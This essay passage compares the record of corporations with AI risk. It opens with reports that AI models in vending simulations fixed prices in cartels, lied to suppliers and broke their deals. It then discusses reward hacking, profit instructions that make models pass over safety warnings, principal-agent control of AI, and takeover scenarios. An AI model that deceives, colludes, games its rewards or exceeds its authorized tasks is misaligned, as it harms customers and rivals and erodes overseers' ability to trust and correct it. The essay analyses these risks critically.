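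In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, and that in Arena it had formed a cartel to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier models and avoided their other deceptions, but also made less money. A few weeks later, Claude Fable 5 returned to the old tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. It was the only one of three models in Arena to propose fixing prices, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs in Andon Labs' other business simulations.

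The models also break their illegal agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

Human buyers also bluff about rival offers, and nobody lost real money in these simulations. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models knew they were in a simulation. They may behave differently in a real business, just as a person who cheats at a board game may be honest at work. Andon Labs' co-founder replied that it is less clear whether models reliably tell simulations from reality in a way that restrains them. In the real shops so far, models have blundered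 more than they have schemed, but the first shop used a much weaker model.

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy in the simulation could make about $63,000 in a year, roughly eight times what Opus 4.6 ended with. Judged by results, these models are far from being maximizers, but they don't behave like satisficers either. A satisficing owner whose machine was making money would have no reason to think of trapping a competitor, yet Fable 5 looked for ways to do it. An agent can search hard enough to find harmful ways of making money and still miss most of the available profit.

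Models told to make as much money as possible behaved very differently from one another, so the instruction can't explain the differences. Their training is the more likely explanation. But the pricing experiments showed that instructions also matter, so a company that wants honest software needs both a suitable model and suitable instructions.

Whether companies will want honest AI models depends partly on whether honesty reduces their profits. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, that kind of trade-off would let unscrupulous companies win. But dataqbs' *Reality the final eval* (2026), a summary of a talk by Andon Labs' founders, reports a contest in which Opus 4.7 deceived suppliers and customers and still lost to GPT-5.5, which used clean tactics. If honest models can win, competition alone won't force companies to choose dishonest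 ones.

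## What the record of corporations shows about AI risk

People have centuries of experience with corporations and very little with powerful AI, so some people use the history of corporations to predict how AI will turn out. Their predictions contradict one another because they rely on different parts of that history.

### Surviving corporations

The most reassuring prediction rests on two premises:

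1. Corporations are powerful agents whose goals conflict with people's.
2. People have lived with corporations for centuries and still control their own affairs.

The conclusion is that people can live with powerful AI too. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on weak points in the case for AI risk, made a more careful argument from the same facts in 2022. She took the standard argument that AI threatens human survival and put "corporation" where it had "AI". In outline, the new version runs as follows:

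- Any given corporation is likely to pursue goals, because organizations that do so are useful and make money.
- Its goals will probably turn out about as badly for people as an empty universe. Most goals give it a reason to control everything. A goal like maximizing revenue might do some good until the corporation had enough power to harm society openly, and nobody has a reliable way to give it a better one.
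- Corporations are far more intelligent than individual people, so they will take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power and money.
- The future will therefore very likely be bad.

A few details of the original argument about AI don't apply to corporations, such as the claim that machine learning can produce goals nobody intended, but Grace didn't think the argument depended on them. She agreed that corporations cause real problems. But people don't generally expect corporations to wipe out humanity, so an argument that seems to prove they will must have a gap. The argument about AI may have the same gap.

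Grace expected people to answer that corporations are different because they consist of people, who can restrain them, and because they may not be clever or consistent enough to take over. She replied that anyone who relies on these differences has to include them in the argument about AI. It would then no longer be enough to say that an AI is smarter than a person and has the wrong goal. She thought an existential catastrophe from AI was a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

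Some of her critics replied that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million workers, or roughly one in 4,000 people worldwide, and they don't all want the same things, whereas AI developers can keep adding computers and running more copies of their systems. On this view, if anyone combined people into a superintelligent corporation, it would be as dangerous as an AI, and its founders would have to be just as careful about its goals.

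This reply gives Grace what she asked for, but it makes the argument harder to prove. The argument's defenders have to show that AI could overpower everyone else combined, and an AI that proves theorems faster than any mathematician might still be unable to do that. Some defenders expect AIs to cooperate much better than people do. For example, two AIs with different goals might train a successor that pursues a mixture of both. But the two AIs would have to know their own goals and pass them on reliably, and people have not yet learned how to reliably give goals to the AIs they build.

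Another objection is that governments are a fairer comparison to AI than companies are. If danger increases with power, the comparison should be with the most powerful organizations, and no company is as powerful as the American or Chinese government. Governments have built thousands of nuclear weapons and have come close to using them by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, but a fully automatic system might have passed the warning on as genuine.

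The record of governments suggests that corporations have been manageable partly because governments are stronger and would not let a company keep nuclear weapons. A corporation could behave very differently where no government was strong enough to stop it. The East India Company, a London trading company with shareholders, conquered much of India and by 1803 had an army of about 260,000 men. Most of the people the company ruled survived, but they did not control their own affairs. The British government took over its territories in 1858. The record of governments doesn't prove that AI will be catastrophic, since no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever.

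Arbital calls the reassuring prediction a case of "precedented therefore harmless", the mistake of assuming that something is safe because people have encountered something similar before. By that reasoning, an exploding star would be safe because people have coped with other sources of heat. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers the conclusion directly from the two premises, but not of Grace, who was asking which differences would make AI dangerous.

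Grace is right that being smarter than a person and having the wrong goal is not enough to make something deadly. But people have kept corporations in check partly because governments could overrule them and employees could refuse to go along. That experience is a poor guide to an AI that didn't need people and that nobody could overrule.

### The charge of distraction

People who think corporations are the real danger often say that fear of AI distracts from it. They argue that corporations already do great harm, and that talk of an AI catastrophe uses up the public's limited attention and money for preventing harm, so people should talk about AI catastrophe less. Researchers have tested whether such talk distracts people from other harms, but they have mostly studied the present harms of AI, such as biased software and misinformation, rather than pollution or cigarettes.

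In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) used articles and interviews to reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk takes attention away from present harms. In their version, such talk brings more investment into AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn the conversation towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. For each of these effects, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms.

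They found the argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success explained both the investment and the fear more simply. Executives have a lot of influence over policy, but in industries such as tobacco they have used it to play risks down. In California, the governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

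This shows that politicians can resist being distracted, not that nobody is trying to distract them. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing prejudice from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. (One of the seven works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk.)

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely or serious various outcomes were.

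In two of the experiments, reading about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, which remained higher. In one experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction. But the difference was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, and a larger experiment a few weeks later did not reproduce it.

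Reading five headlines is very different from following years of news coverage, and the public can worry about a risk without regulators being well funded. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. If an agency moves five of its 20 inspectors to catastrophic risk, it has 15 left for everything else, unless concern about catastrophe also persuades the government to hire more.

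The experiments also can't show whether fear of AI makes people care less about corporate pollution, because no participant was asked about it. Even if it does, the fear could be justified. Incidents in 2026 showed that AI systems sometimes break their developers' rules to get a better score, so the danger is no longer purely hypothetical. Companies built those systems, so a government that held the companies responsible for them would address both corporate misconduct and AI risk.

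### Goals that go wrong by default

Other people take the record of corporations as a warning. They reason that people created corporations to serve human purposes but gave them a goal, profit, that only roughly matches those purposes, and that great harm followed. AI developers also have to use goals that only roughly match what people want, so, on this view, an AI's goals will go wrong unless somebody takes special care.

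Economists can say fairly precisely when profit is a good goal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites a theorem about ideal markets. The theorem applies when sellers compete perfectly, everyone has the same information, and people can trade everything they care about, including clean water downstream of a factory. Voluntary trade then leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this a form of alignment, though the outcome gives little weight to the wishes of people who start with few resources. No real economy meets these conditions, so companies can still profit from harm such as pollution.

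AI developers have seen the same kind of failure. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points, expecting it to finish the race. The program instead learned to score highly by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

A faulty goal doesn't have to be disastrous. Let V(x) be how good an outcome x really is, and let P(x) be the score that an agent tries to maximize. Suppose the two never differ by more than some small amount e. If the agent chooses the outcome a, which has the highest score, and b is the outcome that is really best, then

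V(a) ≥ P(a) − e ≥ P(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e.

So the agent's choice is worse than the best one by at most 2e. If outcomes run from 0 to 100 and the score is never wrong by more than two points, the agent loses at most four points.

Profit reflects the value of an ordinary sale fairly well, but it can badly misstate the value of a plan that involves dumping poison in a river. Suppose a company has 1,000 possible plans, and the most profitable one is a disaster for everyone else. If the company looks at ten plans picked at random and takes the most profitable, it has a 1% chance of choosing the disaster. The chance rises to 50% if it looks at 500 plans, and to 100% if it looks at all 1,000.

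Real companies don't search at random, and a harmful plan may be the first one they think of. But most consider only a few options, so their conduct doesn't show how much harm a maximizer would do with the same goal. Grace describes AI systems that would behave more like ordinary companies. Such a system might try to make Walmart profitable by forecasting sales and planning ahead, without considering manipulating everybody's brains. She thinks many buyers would prefer a system like this, because a more relentless one might harm its own user. They would still tend to buy a more relentless system than is good for everyone else, since other people would suffer some of the harm.

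Giving language models a profit goal already affects how they treat safety. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged company documents that might contain signs of a safety problem. One sentence naming profitability as the main objective made the models more likely to let such signs pass, even though it didn't tell them to discount risk. Milder wording, such as "sound business judgment", had a similar effect. The effect appeared only in borderline cases, and a model that reads one document at a time has less information than a real safety officer.

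*The Profit Alignment Problem* responds to the objection that the models were only following instructions. It argues that companies which tell an AI to maximize shareholder value don't intend it to dismiss safety warnings and would not approve if it did. This is probably true of many companies, but DuPont's executives put off a study of C8 until somebody sued, and they might have welcomed an AI that did the same.

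Corporations therefore provide good evidence that a measurable goal can lead an agent to do harm wherever the measure leaves something out. They provide much less evidence that the harm will be total, because companies' goals overlap with human interests and most companies don't search very hard for ways to increase profit. They also can't show whether training gives an AI the goal its developers chose. The nearest corporate parallel is a manager who was hired to make profits but wants a grander office. However, shareholders know what managers usually want, while developers may not know what an AI wants.

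### Controlling AI like a company

*Governing AI Agents* quotes the law professor Roberto Tallarita, who wrote in 2023 that AI alignment is "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". Shareholders rely on managers who have aims of their own, and have controlled them tolerably well with contracts, oversight and the courts. If an AI is the same kind of agent, the same methods should work on it.

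Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of relying on an agent into three parts: what the principal spends watching the agent, what the agent spends reassuring the principal, and the loss from the agent still acting differently from how the principal would have wanted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to AI. For example, an AI told to resolve customers' complaints quickly might close them without solving anything. A company can review the AI's actions or limit what it can do.

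Letting the AI do more without approval saves money on review but allows more mistakes. Suppose a shop would spend $1,000 a day to check everything its AI does, or lose $3,000 a day to mistakes if it checked nothing. If checking only the payments costs $200 a day and leaves $300 a day in mistakes, that is the cheapest of the three options, at a total of $500 a day.

Better instructions help only up to a point. An ideal contract would specify what the agent should do and be paid in every possible situation, but nobody can write one, because people can't think of everything and courts can't verify everything. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or whether the buyer has to pay for rotten peas.

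Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain how human contracts work despite these gaps. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Adding a rule against breaking vases wouldn't be enough, because the boxes might contain urgent medical supplies, or the vase might be sacred to the patients who need them. They conclude that an AI has to be able to consult the surrounding society's rules, as the worker does.

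Their robot lacked knowledge that AI systems now have. A language model has been trained on enough text about vases, employers and sacred objects to answer sensibly in most of these cases. But the worker also avoids the vase because she cares what happens to her afterwards, and an AI may have learned a rule without having any such reason to follow it.

Economists have also found that strong incentives can backfire when only part of a job is measurable. Mechanics paid for each repair, for example, may recommend repairs nobody needs. Suppose a mechanic divides ten hours between repairs and honest diagnosis, and her value to customers is the product of the hours she spends on each. On a fixed salary she might spend five hours on each, for a value of 25. If a bonus for repairs leads her to spend nine hours on them and one on diagnosis, the value falls to 9. Similarly, if AI developers can't measure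 how considerately a self-driving car treats other drivers, they might do better to reward it less for speed.

One classic remedy is to sell the business to the agent, so that she keeps all the profit and has reason to look after the whole business. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest something comparable for AI. A system that labels photographs on a social network could get rewards that depend on the network's size, advertising revenue and bad publicity, as well as the accuracy of the labels. This might stop it from applying insulting labels that drive users away. But it would also give the system something close to the company's goal, including the company's indifference to people whose suffering doesn't affect revenue.

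All these methods assume that the principal can still reward, correct or dismiss the agent. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that this would become harder as AI improved. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responded to Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who feared that AI systems pursuing easily measured goals would gradually leave people with no real control. Hanson said economists had found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden information and results that depend partly on luck, but had not found that smarter agents are harder to manage. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the resulting losses are modest.

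Hanson expected losses to grow roughly in proportion to what the agent achieves. If an adviser's failings cost a tenth of what he produces, a client keeps $90 million when the adviser produces $100 million, and $180 million when a better adviser produces $200 million. He asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king, choosing advisers, and thought the child would probably be better off with clever ones.

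Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, replied with examples of real child kings in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, who became Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists study agents in places where strong institutions punish betrayal. He added that advisers had deposed many adult rulers too. A commenter replied that the two groups need to be compared. If children lost their thrones no more often than adults, that would be some evidence that a gap in ability between ruler and adviser doesn't make betrayal more likely.

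Armstrong has the stronger case about what the economic models can prove. The models typically give the agent a short list of options that the principal already knows about, such as working hard or slacking. Such models can't show what happens when an agent thinks of something its principal never imagined. Economists have also built very few models in which the principal is less rational than the agent. The existing results are a reason to expect moderate losses from an AI that a court can still punish or its owner can switch off, but they don't support the same expectation for an AI that has escaped such control.

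Moderate losses could still add up. Suppose AI systems own 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. After about 70 years, AI systems would own half the world's wealth. By then, people would be almost eight times richer, so each decision to employ an AI might have looked sensible. But people would have lost much of their influence.

AI systems could get rich in this way only if the law let them own property or people held it for them. *How to Count AIs* argues that the law should be able to punish AI agents themselves, because they may pursue goals in ways their human owners can't predict, and holding the owners liable won't be enough. This is a reason to let AI agents own property, since a court could then punish them by confiscating the assets of an A-corp, the type of company the paper proposes for them. That might work well on an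 agent that wants to keep its assets. But an agent with enough property to fear losing it could also use that property to gain influence, which is how powerful corporations come to shape the rules that govern them.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have terms for some of the deception that AI researchers worry about, such as an agent behaving well until it gets a chance to do otherwise. Borrowing from economics is useful for today's AI systems, since a company that deploys one can review its actions, restrict its access and avoid rewarding only what is easy to measure. These methods would fail against an AI that could avoid review and defy the courts.

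### The companies that build AI

A further argument doesn't depend on any resemblance between corporations and AI:

1. Corporations are building the most powerful AI systems.
2. Corporations tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who can't make them pay for it.
3. A dangerous AI could harm billions of such people.

The conclusion is that companies will take greater risks with AI than the public would accept. If they do and cause a catastrophe, Grace's argument about corporations will prove less absurd than it seemed.

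Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could gain $10 billion by releasing a model early, but this would add a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model kills everyone. The shareholders' expected loss is a thousandth of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so the release looks profitable. The executives would also be risking their own lives, but an American logger faces about the same chance of death in a year. Across the world's eight billion people, the expected toll is eight million deaths. The threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter the company, because no one would survive to bring one.

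Leading developers do sometimes hold back a model over safety concerns. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI has since said that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

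This is evidence against the idea that AI companies release whatever they can sell. But a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision, because customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also soon had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in mid-November.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the center accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The signers included safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

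The number of signatures doesn't show that the accusation is true, and people who disagree so deeply about AI probably signed for different reasons. The organizers object more specifically that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. A company can defend such a decision by arguing that less careful rivals would take the lead if it stopped alone. That may be correct, but every developer can make the same argument, just as every chair workshop on the river can argue that its competitors would dump their varnish anyway.

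OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but the law doesn't specify how much profit their directors should give up for the public good. A company's own safety standard works like a satisficer's aspiration level. The company holds a model back until it meets the standard, but it can also lower the standard if meeting it becomes too expensive. OpenAI's decision in September shows that such a standard can delay a product by some weeks. A much harder test would be holding back a model that customers liked and rivals were about to match, because the model endangered people who would never use it.
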